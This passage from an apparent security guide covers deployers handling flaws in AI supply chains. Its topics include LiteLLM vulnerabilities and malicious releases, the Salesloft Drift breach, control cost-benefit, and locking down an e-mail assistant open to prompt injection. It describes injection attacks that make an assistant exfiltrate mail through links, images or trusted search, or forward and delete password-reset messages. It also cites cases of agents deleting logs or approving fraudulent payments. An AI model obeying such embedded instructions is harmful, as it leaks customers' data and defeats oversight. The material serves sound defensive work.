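The affected range LiteLLM gives for CVE-2026-42208 has a lower limit, so a company running 1.81.12 would have avoided that flaw but been exposed to others. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* warns that companies that had upgraded only to versions 1.83.7 through 1.83.13, to remove the command flaw, were still exposed to the three flaws Obsidian found. OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* lists 1.84.0 as the fixed version.

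The version with the highest number is not always the safest, either. LiteLLM later reported that on 21 October, eight days after Check Point's analysis, its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, that stole credentials. A deployer following general advice to install the latest version could have installed it that day, and checking the signature would not have revealed the problem. Attackers had also published malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March. LiteLLM then published hashes of the releases it had audited, which customers could compare with their own files.

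Version matching can also fail in smaller ways. OSV's entry for the configuration flaw gives a range covering everything before 1.83.0, but its explicit list of versions omits 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, so a scanner that used only the list would miss them. A scanner might also wrongly report 1.78.0+echo.1 as vulnerable because 1.78.0 is lower than 1.83.0, although OSV's *ECHO-f909-9693-1f3f* (2026) gives it as a repaired build from another distributor.

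Whether a deployment is affected can depend on its settings as much as its version number. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-390* (2026) describes a critical login flaw that affects LiteLLM only if the deployer has enabled one form of authentication, which is off by default. The deployer should check the setting in the running system, because an administrator may have changed it after installation.

A deployer should also check the advisory again before closing a case, because its version information may be corrected. Safety's *PyPi* records one such correction to an older LiteLLM advisory. LiteLLM also plans to distribute fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities privately before it publishes the patch and the advisory, so a deployer outside that arrangement could, for a while, find no entry for a flaw that affects it.

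### Finding direct and embedded copies

A company can run LiteLLM as a gateway or include it in a program as a library. It may also have copies that none of its staff chose to install. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports Check Point's warning that LiteLLM is built into many other AI platforms. ITPro reports 97 million downloads a month, but this figure does not measure how many organisations are exposed, and neither does the download total for MCP.

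Direct copies are easier to find. The deployer can search the lists of installed packages on its servers and developers' computers, then look inside *container images*, which bundle a program with the software it needs. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers told customers to check local environments, automated build systems, container builds and deployment logs. Logs matter because a build system may install a package, use it briefly and delete it, leaving nothing for a later scan to find.

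The deployer should then compare the installed version with the one that is running. A gateway that started before an upgrade can keep the old code in memory until someone restarts it. Several copies may also run behind one address, so an administrator who checks only one could miss an old copy.

To check copies of LiteLLM embedded in other products, the deployer needs help from those products' suppliers. It can ask each supplier whether its product includes LiteLLM, in which release, and whether customers or outsiders can reach the affected function. Some suppliers publish their own notices. CodeAnt AI's *CVE-2026-35029* links to three Red Hat update notices, which suggests that Red Hat supplies software containing LiteLLM. Customers of such products should install the supplier's fixed version, because replacing LiteLLM themselves may break the product.

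The organisation also has to check the versions of the libraries that LiteLLM uses. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that an attacker at first appeared to need a valid key to exploit the command flaw. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the Starlette web library that was fixed in version 1.0.1, could remove that requirement. A company that had recorded its LiteLLM version but not its Starlette version might have thought that only users with a valid key could attack it.

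### Why an upgrade does not recover a stolen key

An upgrade stops attackers from using a flaw to take more keys, but any key they have already copied still works. They can keep using the victim's account, at the victim's expense, without going through the repaired gateway.

The deployer has to revoke the old key with the supplier that issued it and create a new one. It should close the flaw first, or the attacker may steal the new key. If the deployer has evidence that someone else is using the old key, it should revoke that key at once and accept that the assistant will stop working until the gateway is safe.

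Check Point advises customers to replace keys if they find any sign of unauthorised access before the upgrade. That threshold is too high for the configuration flaw, because an intruder who could run code on the server could also have altered its logs. A company whose affected gateway had many users, or was open to the internet, should replace the keys even if it finds no trace of an attack. A company with two trusted users on an isolated network could reasonably keep its keys if it finds no such trace.

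Other credentials matter besides model keys. For the login flaw, LiteLLM tells exposed customers to replace keys created during the *exposure window*, the time when someone could have used the flaw against them, and to look for unexpected changes to users and settings. An attacker may have created an account that still works after the upgrade. The gateway may also have copied keys elsewhere. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that, in some configurations, it had written customers' keys into usage logs and into data sent to monitoring systems.

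### Bills of materials and VEX

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a product and their versions, including the libraries that those components use. If every supplier provided one, the deployer could search its SBOMs for "litellm" and find many embedded copies in minutes. An SBOM's accuracy depends on the process that produced it, and each SBOM describes one build, so the deployer needs a new one for each release.

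An *AI bill of materials* extends the list to models and data. It may give a model's name, developer, hash, licence and training datasets, along with the software that runs it. If the developer of a downloaded model announced that someone had tampered with certain weights, the deployer could compare hashes to find all its products that use those weights.

An SBOM shows the deployer that a product contains a component, but not whether anyone can exploit the component's flaw in that product. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a format for providing that information. A VEX statement links a product version to a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. If the status is "not affected", the issuer also gives a reason, such as that the product never runs the vulnerable code.

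A LiteLLM blog post gives a good example of the reasoning, although it is not a VEX file. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM stated that its gateway was not affected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs that package. Anyone can check this explanation against the source code. LiteLLM also warned customers who had installed the package themselves alongside LiteLLM, since a statement about one product does not cover other software on the same machine.

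These documents are much weaker evidence for a hosted model. Suppose the e-mail company's model supplier provides an AI bill of materials naming a snapshot, a safety filter and the software that runs them. The company has no files to check against the list. If the supplier changes the filter the next day, the list will be out of date and the company may see no difference.

VEX can still help when a hosted service has a conventional bug. The supplier could state that its European service did not use an affected LiteLLM release on a given date, and the company could keep that statement in the case record. VEX is poorly suited to prompt injection. When the weakness is in the model itself, it usually has no CVE identifier, and there is no particular line of code whose absence would justify "not affected". "Fixed" would also be misleading if the supplier had only made an attack less likely to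 succeed. For these weaknesses, the company needs the supplier's test results, with the model snapshot, settings and number of attempts.

### Sorting the organisation's deployments

Suppose the e-mail company's gateway is LiteLLM and the company now checks all its systems for the redirection flaw, CVE-2026-59823. It gives each deployment a status and a reason:

| Deployment | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
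| Gateway for the e-mail assistant, LiteLLM 1.83.7 | Affected | The release is earlier than 1.83.9 |
| Developers' test gateway, upgraded from 1.82.6 to 1.96.2 | Fixed but unverified | The new release should include the fix, but nobody has checked that every running copy uses it |
| Reporting script with LiteLLM 1.82.6 as a library | Not affected | A developer confirmed that the script never starts the gateway and accepts no requests from other users |
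| Mail connector | Not affected | The supplier stated in writing that the installed release does not contain LiteLLM |
| Assistant in the office software | Unknown | The supplier has not said whether its service uses LiteLLM |
| Container left running by a former employee | Unknown | Nobody has yet been able to inspect its contents |

Many scans would flag the reporting script because its package version is in the affected range. The developer's check justifies the different status, and the company should repeat the check if someone later turns the script into a service for other staff.

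The company needs evidence to record a deployment as "not affected", and it has none for a deployment whose status is unknown. If it had 20 deployments, of which 5 were affected, 9 were not affected and 6 were unknown, and it recorded the unknown ones as unaffected, it would be telling managers that 75% were clear when it had established this for only 45%.

The error also tends to last, because nobody follows up a deployment marked "not affected". Suppose the office assistant's supplier replies a month later that its service ran LiteLLM 1.83.7 until the previous week. If the company had marked the assistant "not affected", it would have left the assistant's keys in use for that whole month.

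## Why local controls should not wait for the supplier

A company that finds an affected gateway can upgrade it the same day if a fixed release exists. If there is no fix, or the supplier has not said whether its service is affected, the company may already have a *standing control*, a local protection that was in place before anyone knew of the flaw. It can also add an *interim mitigation*, a local measure that makes harm less likely or less severe until the supplier repairs the flaw.

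The argument for acting before the supplier does has four premises:

- The deployer is exposed before a fix arrives.
- Nobody can be sure when the fix will arrive or whether it will be complete.
- The deployer controls some of the conditions that make harm possible, such as which data the component can read.
- A proportionate control costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

In most cases where a supplier's model or API is vulnerable, the deployer is exposed, does not know how long the exposure will last, and can do something about it. Whether a particular control's benefits outweigh its drawbacks varies much more, and when they do not, the argument for applying it before the supplier's fix fails.

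### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Attackers can exploit a flaw before the supplier releases a patch. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* gives the 2025 figure as "under seven days", which wrongly suggests that deployers have several days after the patch.

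A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull the average time to exploitation below zero, even if attackers exploit most flaws only after a patch. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them by the day the CVE entry appeared, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which gives fuller figures, reports that attackers exploited another 15% within 31 days of publication and about 30% after more than a year. A flaw that attackers have not exploited in its first month may therefore still need a control.

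Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of only five days, but this is the time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited. CISA's list is shorter than VulnCheck's and included only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy servers. All these companies sell security services, and the gap between 5 and 80 days comes at least partly from what they chose to count.

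Attackers have sometimes exploited flaws in AI software very quickly. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that an attacker had taken data from a decoy server within 25 hours of the disclosure of a flaw in Langflow, an open-source framework for building AI agents. Attackers exploited the LiteLLM database flaw, CVE-2026-42208, within 36 hours, before anyone had published a working exploit, according to The Hacker News (2026). SC Media reports that LiteLLM's maintainers had offered a settings change for customers who could not upgrade immediately.

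Customers remain exposed after a fix comes out, and the fix itself can help attackers. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes an AI system that Google found in November 2026. The system compares software before and after a fix to work out what changed, then attacks websites that still run the old version. Many organisations patch slowly enough to give attackers time to do this. SecurityWeek reports Verizon's finding that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, and that organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list.

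An attack on PaperCut, a print-management product, shows how fast automation can make an attack. Four days after an advisory in August 2026, an attacker began building exploits with AI agents and broke into the first victim in under four hours, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*. The security company GreyNoise eventually identified 395 victims in 48 countries. A web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the software, stopped at least one attempt. This shows that a local control can stop an attack that many organisations did not have time to patch against, though one blocked attempt is little evidence of how well firewalls work in general.

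It is less clear how far AI has shortened the time to exploitation overall. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace. Garrity is more sceptical, because roughly 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable earlier periods, even though the number of new CVEs had grown sharply. However, his data end in June, before the PaperCut attack. Verizon's researchers also blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploitation, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. On either view, a deployer has reason to act early, since it would be exposed for weeks even if attackers became no faster.

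### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its supplier, Salesloft, held them so that Drift could reach each customer's Salesforce account.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This figure counts targets rather than victims, since CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes Okta among the 700 or so targets, and Okta says it lost nothing.

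The internet services company Cloudflare was one of the victims. Its own account, Cloudflare (2025), and that of Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give these dates:

| August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 17 | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
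| 20 | Salesloft, working with Salesforce, revokes Drift's connections and publishes a notice |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 | Cloudflare removes all Salesloft software and widens its investigation |
| 28 | Google announces that the attacker also had tokens for Drift's e-mail connection |

An attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases three days before Salesloft cut off the attacker's access and six days before anyone told Cloudflare about the problem. Nothing Cloudflare did after being notified could have prevented the theft.

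Cloudflare could still limit what the attacker did next. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests, and Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker mainly wanted such credentials. Cloudflare searched the copied text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them. It saw no suspicious activity involving those tokens, although this does not show whether replacing them prevented an attack.

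The supplier's first description of the breach was also incomplete. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google then found that on 9 August the attacker had used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens itself and disabled the connection. A customer that relied on Salesloft's statement might have left its e-mail connection open until then.

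One of Okta's tokens was stolen too, but the company says the attacker could not use it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, and that the attempts came from an unlisted address. Okta had required such restrictions for critical services since late 2023, according to its *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025).

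Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July 2025 for unrelated reasons, but left its token active until the end of August while it checked that nothing still used the token. Salesforce warned Zscaler a week after the thefts ended. Zscaler revoked the token immediately, but its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that this "didn't really matter" by then.

The contrast between these companies is only suggestive, because they differed in more than their address restrictions and the attacker may have tried harder against some than others. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the attempts against Okta were brief and probably came from one automated script. A more persistent attacker might have looked for a way to connect from an approved address. The account of Okta's success also comes from Okta itself, which sells identity and access products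 and promotes them in both of its posts.

Okta's explanation of why the attempts failed is better evidence than the difference in outcomes. A thief can't use a token that works only from Drift's own servers unless they can also send requests through those servers. Okta adds that it escaped a similar attack on another supplier, Gainsight, later in 2025, but its post doesn't describe any blocked attempt in that case, so attackers may not have tried.

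Drift was also a breach of a supplier, not a known flaw that customers were waiting to have fixed. When CyberScoop reported on it, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker obtained the tokens. Okta's protection was in place before the attack, so the case directly supports standing controls. It gives weaker support to measures that a deployer starts after a warning, because the warning reached Cloudflare and Zscaler too late to prevent the theft.

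### Working out whether a control is worth its cost

Suppose the e-mail company expects to wait 20 weeks for a gateway fix, and an attack exploiting the flaw would cost the company and its customers €2 million. A control would cost €40,000, including lost work, and cut the weekly chance of exploitation by 70%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the weekly chance stays constant and the loss can happen only once.

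If the chance of an attack in any one week is *p*, the chance of at least one attack in 20 weeks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. At 0.5% a week, this is 9.5%. The control lowers the weekly chance to 0.15% and the 20-week chance to 3.0%, a reduction of about 6.6 percentage points. If an attack would cause a loss of €2 million, the control reduces the expected loss by about €132,000.

| Weekly chance without the control | Chance over 20 weeks without it | Chance over 20 weeks with it | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the control |
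|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 3.0% | About €132,000 | €40,000 |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 0.3% | About €14,000 | €40,000 |

The control breaks even at a weekly chance of about 0.15%. At 0.5%, it prevents more than three times its cost in expected loss, so the company should not wait. At 0.05%, it costs almost three times as much as it saves, so the company should look for a cheaper control or accept the risk.

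No company can measure its weekly chance of attack that precisely, but it can start from a general rate. In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published CVEs. If the company took 1.4% as its chance of an attack over the whole window, the control would prevent about €20,000 of expected loss, half its cost. That rate is probably too high for an ordinary flaw, since attackers who exploit a flaw somewhere may never reach this company, but it may be far too low for a gateway that is open to the internet and stores valuable keys.

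The company can then adjust its estimate to the facts of the case. A directive that CISA (2026) issued to US federal agencies in June uses four criteria, according to ExecutiveGov: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. The first three mostly affect the chance of an attack, and the last affects the size of the loss.

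How long the fix takes also matters, especially if the company has to pay the control's whole cost at the start. At 0.5% a week, the control would prevent only about €28,000 of loss in four weeks and would not repay its cost until the sixth week. A control that costs €2,000 a week carries less of this risk, because the company can stop paying once it has verified the fix.

If the company waited four weeks for its supplier's answer before introducing the control, the control would prevent about €105,000 of losses instead of €132,000.

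A weak control can cost more than the loss it prevents, even when the danger is high. If the weekly chance of a loss were 0.5%, a control that cut that chance by 20% instead of 70% would prevent about €37,000 of loss, slightly less than it cost. The company should therefore ask what evidence it has that a control would work against this particular flaw.

The €2 million must include harm to customers whose letters might leak, even if they would never claim compensation. A company that counts only its own costs will choose too little protection. A small firm that could not survive a €2 million loss may reasonably pay more than the calculation supports, as people do when they buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

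### Objections to acting early

Suppliers can often prevent harm more cheaply than their customers can. If 700 customers each spent €40,000 on their own controls, they would spend €28 million in total, and a supplier could probably protect its tokens for much less. Bradbury argues that Demonstrating Proof of Possession would have avoided the central problem in the Drift attack. This technique ties a token to the program that first received it, so a thief cannot use a copy elsewhere. Okta sells products that support the technique, but the reasoning is sound.

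This is a good reason to demand such protections in contracts and to buy from suppliers that offer them, but that does not help a customer whose supplier has not built them yet. The customer may also be the only party that can take the easiest precaution. Zscaler knew in July that it no longer used Drift, and revoking the token then would have taken almost no effort. Curry said that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, so Zscaler had no warning from it that the token was at risk. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, writing that "we own the consequences" when attackers compromise them.

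Local controls may also weaken a supplier's incentive to repair the flaw. Customers who have protected themselves complain less, and the supplier may cite their precautions to justify giving the repair a lower priority. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. Customers can reduce it by keeping the case open and telling the supplier about the weekly burden of the control. They should also record how severe the flaw would be without the control, so that the control does not make the flaw look harmless. Okta says it continues to press suppliers that lack the protections it wants. If organisations withheld local controls to put pressure on the supplier, they would leave their own customers' data exposed and make people who had no part in the dispute bear the risk.

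Lack of skill is a more serious difficulty. Okta describes its address restrictions as a significant effort that included routing all employees through a private network. Bradbury said such restrictions can take days or weeks of testing, and they are impossible if the service does not support them. A ten-person firm can't be expected to do the same. But small organisations are attacked too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that about half the victims of the PaperCut attack were schools.

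A small deployer should therefore prefer simple measures that it can check. It can disable a connector, revoke a token or stop uploading confidential documents without understanding the flaw in detail. These measures are cruder than a well-designed address restriction and may disrupt more work, but a firm is less likely to get them wrong. A complicated control that nobody in the firm can test may only give false confidence.

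Controls disrupt useful work, and the calculation has to include that disruption. When Cloudflare learned of the breach, it disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, then reconnected them one at a time with new credentials over the following days. It has not published how much this disrupted its work. In some settings, the disruption could itself cause harm, for example if a hospital switched off a system that helped staff notice urgent cases.

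Staff may also get around a control that makes their jobs too difficult. If the e-mail company switches off its assistant without a replacement, some employees may paste customers' letters into a chatbot they use at home. CPO Magazine reports that, in Verizon's study, "shadow IT" (tools that staff use without their employer's approval) had become one of the three main sources of risk to data. A narrower control, such as letting the assistant draft replies but not send them, may lower the total risk more than a complete ban that employees ignore.

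Early action could also reveal a confidential flaw. If a supplier privately warns its customers about a connector and hundreds of them disable it that afternoon, outsiders may guess why. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw after he told them only roughly what it was about. This is one person's experience with open-source software, whose code anyone can search, but it suggests that even a vague hint is riskier than it used to be.

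Attackers may also try to exploit a flaw before the supplier releases a fix, as they did with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Ezra and Zhang report that news of the flaws leaked in October 2026 before the fix was ready, and that Amazon's decoy servers recorded the first attempts to exploit them 12 hours before its release. The Costa Rica News puts the first attempt four days before the release. On either account, customers who waited for the fix were exposed to attackers who already knew about the flaws.

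A deployer can usually act without revealing much about the flaw. Outsiders cannot see that an assistant has lost access to a folder, though they may notice that a public chatbot has disappeared. If a change would be visible, the deployer can describe it as maintenance or agree on the timing with the supplier. Standing controls reveal even less, because they were in place before the deployer learned of the flaw. If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy protects customers much less and is a poor reason to delay.

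### When to suspend use and when to accept the risk

Suspending a component is justified when an attacker could plausibly reach it, a successful attack would cause serious harm, and no narrower measure would reliably prevent that harm. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw makes the case much stronger, but the deployer does not need to wait for such evidence if the possible harm is grave. For some high-risk AI systems, the law will also require suspension.

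If strangers could make the e-mail company's assistant send out confidential letters, the company should first remove the assistant's permission to send mail. If the assistant could still leak the letters by another route, the company should switch it off and let staff write their own replies. That would be slow and annoying, but the company could switch the assistant back on in a minute, whereas it could never recall a leaked letter.

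A short suspension can also make sense while the deployer finds out how bad the problem is. If it will take two days to learn whether outsiders can reach the gateway, switching it off for those two days is likely to do little harm, and the deployer can then use what it has learned to choose a longer-term control. This works less well when people depend on the service for their safety, because the deployer then needs a manual substitute before it switches anything off.

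Suspension does not deal with an attacker who has already got in. Cloudflare's attacker, for example, had been gone for six days when the notice arrived. According to CyberScoop, CISA's directive gives a federal agency three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and also requires it to check whether anyone has already compromised its systems. The directive does not bind private companies, but they should make the same check.

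Accepting the risk is reasonable when an attack is unlikely, the possible loss is small, or every effective control would do more harm than it prevents. CISA's directive likewise lets agencies defer action on lower-risk flaws so they can deal with urgent ones sooner. A company with 30 open cases cannot spend €40,000 on each, and trying would probably delay the important ones.

The e-mail company might accept the risk for a test gateway that holds only invented letters and a key with a low spending limit. If the worst loss were €20,000, the €40,000 control would prevent only about €1,300 of expected loss, even at 0.5% a week. The company could leave the gateway alone until the fix arrived, or delete it if nobody needed it.

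A deployer needs a reason to think a risk is low before accepting it, and a supplier's silence does not provide one. Managers also should not accept a serious risk to customers just because the contract or the law would spare the company from paying for the harm.

The case record should list the events that would reopen the decision, such as a report of real attacks, a published exploit, or a change that makes the component reachable from the internet. Any of these could raise the weekly chance from 0.05% to 0.5%, which would make the €40,000 control that the company sensibly rejected worth buying.

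## Limiting permissions and monitoring while the case is open

A company that decides not to wait for its supplier has to change its own systems. Suppose the e-mail company stops its assistant from sending mail while the supplier works on a prompt injection flaw. This is an interim mitigation, and the company will later have to decide whether to restore the permission. If the assistant had never been able to send mail, the same restriction would be a standing control and would stay in place after the case closed. Either way, the flaw remains until the supplier fixes it. If the company accepts the risk, it leaves the permission as it was.

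The US standards institute NIST covers "temporary alternatives to patching" in its guidance on routine and emergency patching. The security vendor SecPod summarises NIST's possible responses to a vulnerability as accepting, mitigating, transferring or avoiding the risk. Insurance transfers some of the cost but wouldn't stop customers' letters from leaking. "Mitigate" here covers both installing a patch and restricting a component that still has the flaw, so a reader who finds only "mitigated" in a case record can't tell whether the flaw is still there.

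An interim mitigation for prompt injection may have to become permanent, because the supplier may never remove the flaw completely. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an assistant that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. The deploying organisation can use these three conditions to decide what to restrict.

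The e-mail assistant has all three elements. Its mailbox holds confidential letters and messages from strangers, and it can send mail. Since it can't do its job without reading mail, the easiest element to remove is usually the ability to send data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind and notes that their suppliers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound route. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed one such flaw in Copilot, known as EchoLeak, before it affected customers.

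A customer can recreate the problem by connecting another tool, and the assistant's supplier may be unable to prevent this. Sometimes one tool is enough, as in Willison's example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone could file, read private code and publish changes.

Removing one of the three elements prevents this kind of theft but leaves other harms possible. Willison imagines an e-mail that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. An assistant without permission to send e-mail could not forward the messages but might still delete them.

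| Element removed | What the attacker can no longer do | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Steal confidential letters through the assistant | The assistant sends fraudulent mail in the company's name |
| Untrusted content | Give the assistant instructions by writing to it | Someone uses a stolen token, or the assistant makes a mistake of its own |
| A way out | Receive stolen data | The assistant deletes messages, or puts false bank details in a summary |

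Data can leave by routes that are easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can pass on stolen data by loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. Data can also leak through trusted destinations. In *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, Okemwa (2026) reports that security researchers found a Copilot flaw that exposed company files and authentication codes. Many companies would have listed Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, as a safe destination.

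### Reducing the assistant's permissions step by step

Suppose that on Monday 1 June an employee finds that the assistant obeyed an instruction in a stranger's e-mail. The company reproduces the problem with invented e-mails and reports it to the supplier, which replies that it is investigating. The assistant can read every mailbox and a shared customer folder, send and delete mail, and create forwarding rules. It also has tools for reading web pages, using the calendar and changing the customer database. Its server can connect to any internet address, and its access token works from anywhere for 90 days.

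Each limit has to be enforced outside the model, so that the mail service, gateway or firewall blocks a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. Adding "never send mail" to the system prompt isn't enough, because a hostile message might override that instruction too. To test a limit, an administrator can bypass the model and attempt the action with the assistant's own credentials. A reply from the assistant that it isn't allowed to do something is little evidence that the limit is enforced.

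The steps below start with limiting the data the assistant can reach and end with switching it off. But the company should first remove whichever dangerous permission it can remove fastest, which here is probably permission to send mail.

The company limits the assistant's data sources to the shared enquiries inbox. Attackers can then no longer use the assistant to reach personnel files or legal advice, but they can still write to that inbox and may still obtain other customers' letters from it. Staff lose summaries of their own mail, and the assistant's drafts lack background from the customer folder. To check the limit, the administrator uses the assistant's token to request a test message from the finance mailbox. The mail service should refuse the request. The company must also delete any search index the assistant built earlier, since it may hold text from mailboxes the assistant is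 no longer allowed to read.

Withholding a message at the mail service is safer than passing it to the assistant and relying on the assistant to ignore it. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled e-mails because it did not follow customers' settings, which were correct. Microsoft maintained that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", according to Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*.

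**Read and write rights.** Next, the assistant loses permission to send, delete or move mail and to create rules, but it can still read the inbox and write drafts. This prevents it from sending fraudulent mail by itself or destroying messages. It may still put one customer's information into a draft addressed to another, and a busy employee may send it. Removing the right to send also stops automatic acknowledgements. The administrator tests sending and deletion separately, because some mail services combine the right to create drafts with the right to delete. In that case, the gateway has to block deletion.

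The company switches off the web, calendar and database tools, so a hostile message can no longer change a customer's record and the assistant stops reading web pages that might contain further instructions. The mail tools remain open to misuse, and staff must look up orders themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped write, recommends an approved list of tools and versions. It also warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may keep using an outdated approval. The administrator should therefore restart every copy of the assistant, then request a removed tool directly through the gateway to check that the request is refused.

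**Outbound connections.** A firewall rule now lets the assistant's server reach only the mail service and the model supplier's API, which stops the server from sending data directly to an attacker's machine. Data can still leave through an employee's browser if a summary contains a remote image or a link, so the company displays the assistant's output as plain text, and staff lose link previews and some formatting. The administrator tests the rule by trying to connect from the server to an outside address that the company controls and checking that the firewall recorded a refusal.

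**Token lifetime and place of use.** The company replaces the 90-day token with tokens that last an hour and work only from the gateway's address. It also has to revoke the old token. A thief who copied one of the new tokens could do little with it elsewhere, as the attacker found with Okta's token in the Drift breach. But this step hardly affects the open vulnerability, because a hostile e-mail acts through the real assistant, which has a valid token and connects from the right address. Staff should notice no difference unless renewal fails and the assistant stops. To check the limits, the administrator tries a new token from another address and again after an hour. Both attempts should fail.

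**Human approval.** If customer service can't manage without sending mail through the assistant, the company can restore that permission but have the mail service hold each message until an employee approves it. This should catch a message addressed to an obvious stranger, but it may miss a subtle change in a familiar reply, especially if one person approves 300 messages a day. Replies also take longer. The employee should see the actual recipient, text and attachments, because the model's description of the message could be misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that system designers or operators, rather than the AI system, decide which actions need approval. The administrator tests the hold by trying to send a message without approval.

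If these measures fail their tests or leave too much risk, the company suspends the assistant by revoking its token and disabling its route through the gateway. No new harm can then come through the assistant, but staff have to write every reply themselves. Any forwarding rule the assistant created in the mail service keeps working until someone deletes it. The administrator checks that the revoked token no longer works, then checks the mail service's log the next day for activity from scheduled jobs. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that such systems may keep their access if organisations are slow to decommission them.

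### What to log

The company needs records that connect each of the assistant's actions to the text that prompted it. Neither the prompts nor the sent messages alone would show both what the assistant did with the mailbox and why.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Model snapshot, version of the system prompt, enabled tools | Whether the flaw was present at the time |
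| Retrieved sources | An identifier for every message, file or web page the model read | Which text contained the instruction |
| Tool calls | The tool, the details of the request and the result, including refusals | What the assistant did or tried to do |
| Permissions used | The account and token, and the person or message that started the task | Whose authority the assistant was using |
| Data volume | Messages read and amount of data sent | Whether the activity was unusually large |
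| Destinations | Mail recipients and internet addresses | Where data may have gone |

Organisations can easily forget to log the person or message that started a task. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing assistant that an attacker uses to change contracts and approve payments. Because the assistant acts under its own trusted identity, the log entries look legitimate, which delays discovery of the attack.

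The assistant must not be able to alter these records. In another of the directorate's examples, an assistant installs software updates, and a malicious employee asks it to clean up the firewall logs as well. It deletes them because its permissions allow this. The guidance recommends giving such systems no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

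Deciding whether to keep the full text of prompts and answers is harder. David C suggests that a deployer may need it to identify suspicious activity. But Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that putting such text in a general audit log would violate users' privacy, and that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could read it all. The company can keep the records listed in the table in its general log and store the full text separately, where fewer people can read it and it is deleted sooner. It should pause deletion when it opens a case. For high-risk systems, any deletion date must also meet the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping automatically generated logs.

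### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose the assistant makes 100,000 calls to the model each day, and one of them contains a malicious instruction. A detector that catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones will raise about 500 false alarms a day. It will catch the real attack on 19 days out of 20 on average, so only about one alarm in 530 will be genuine.

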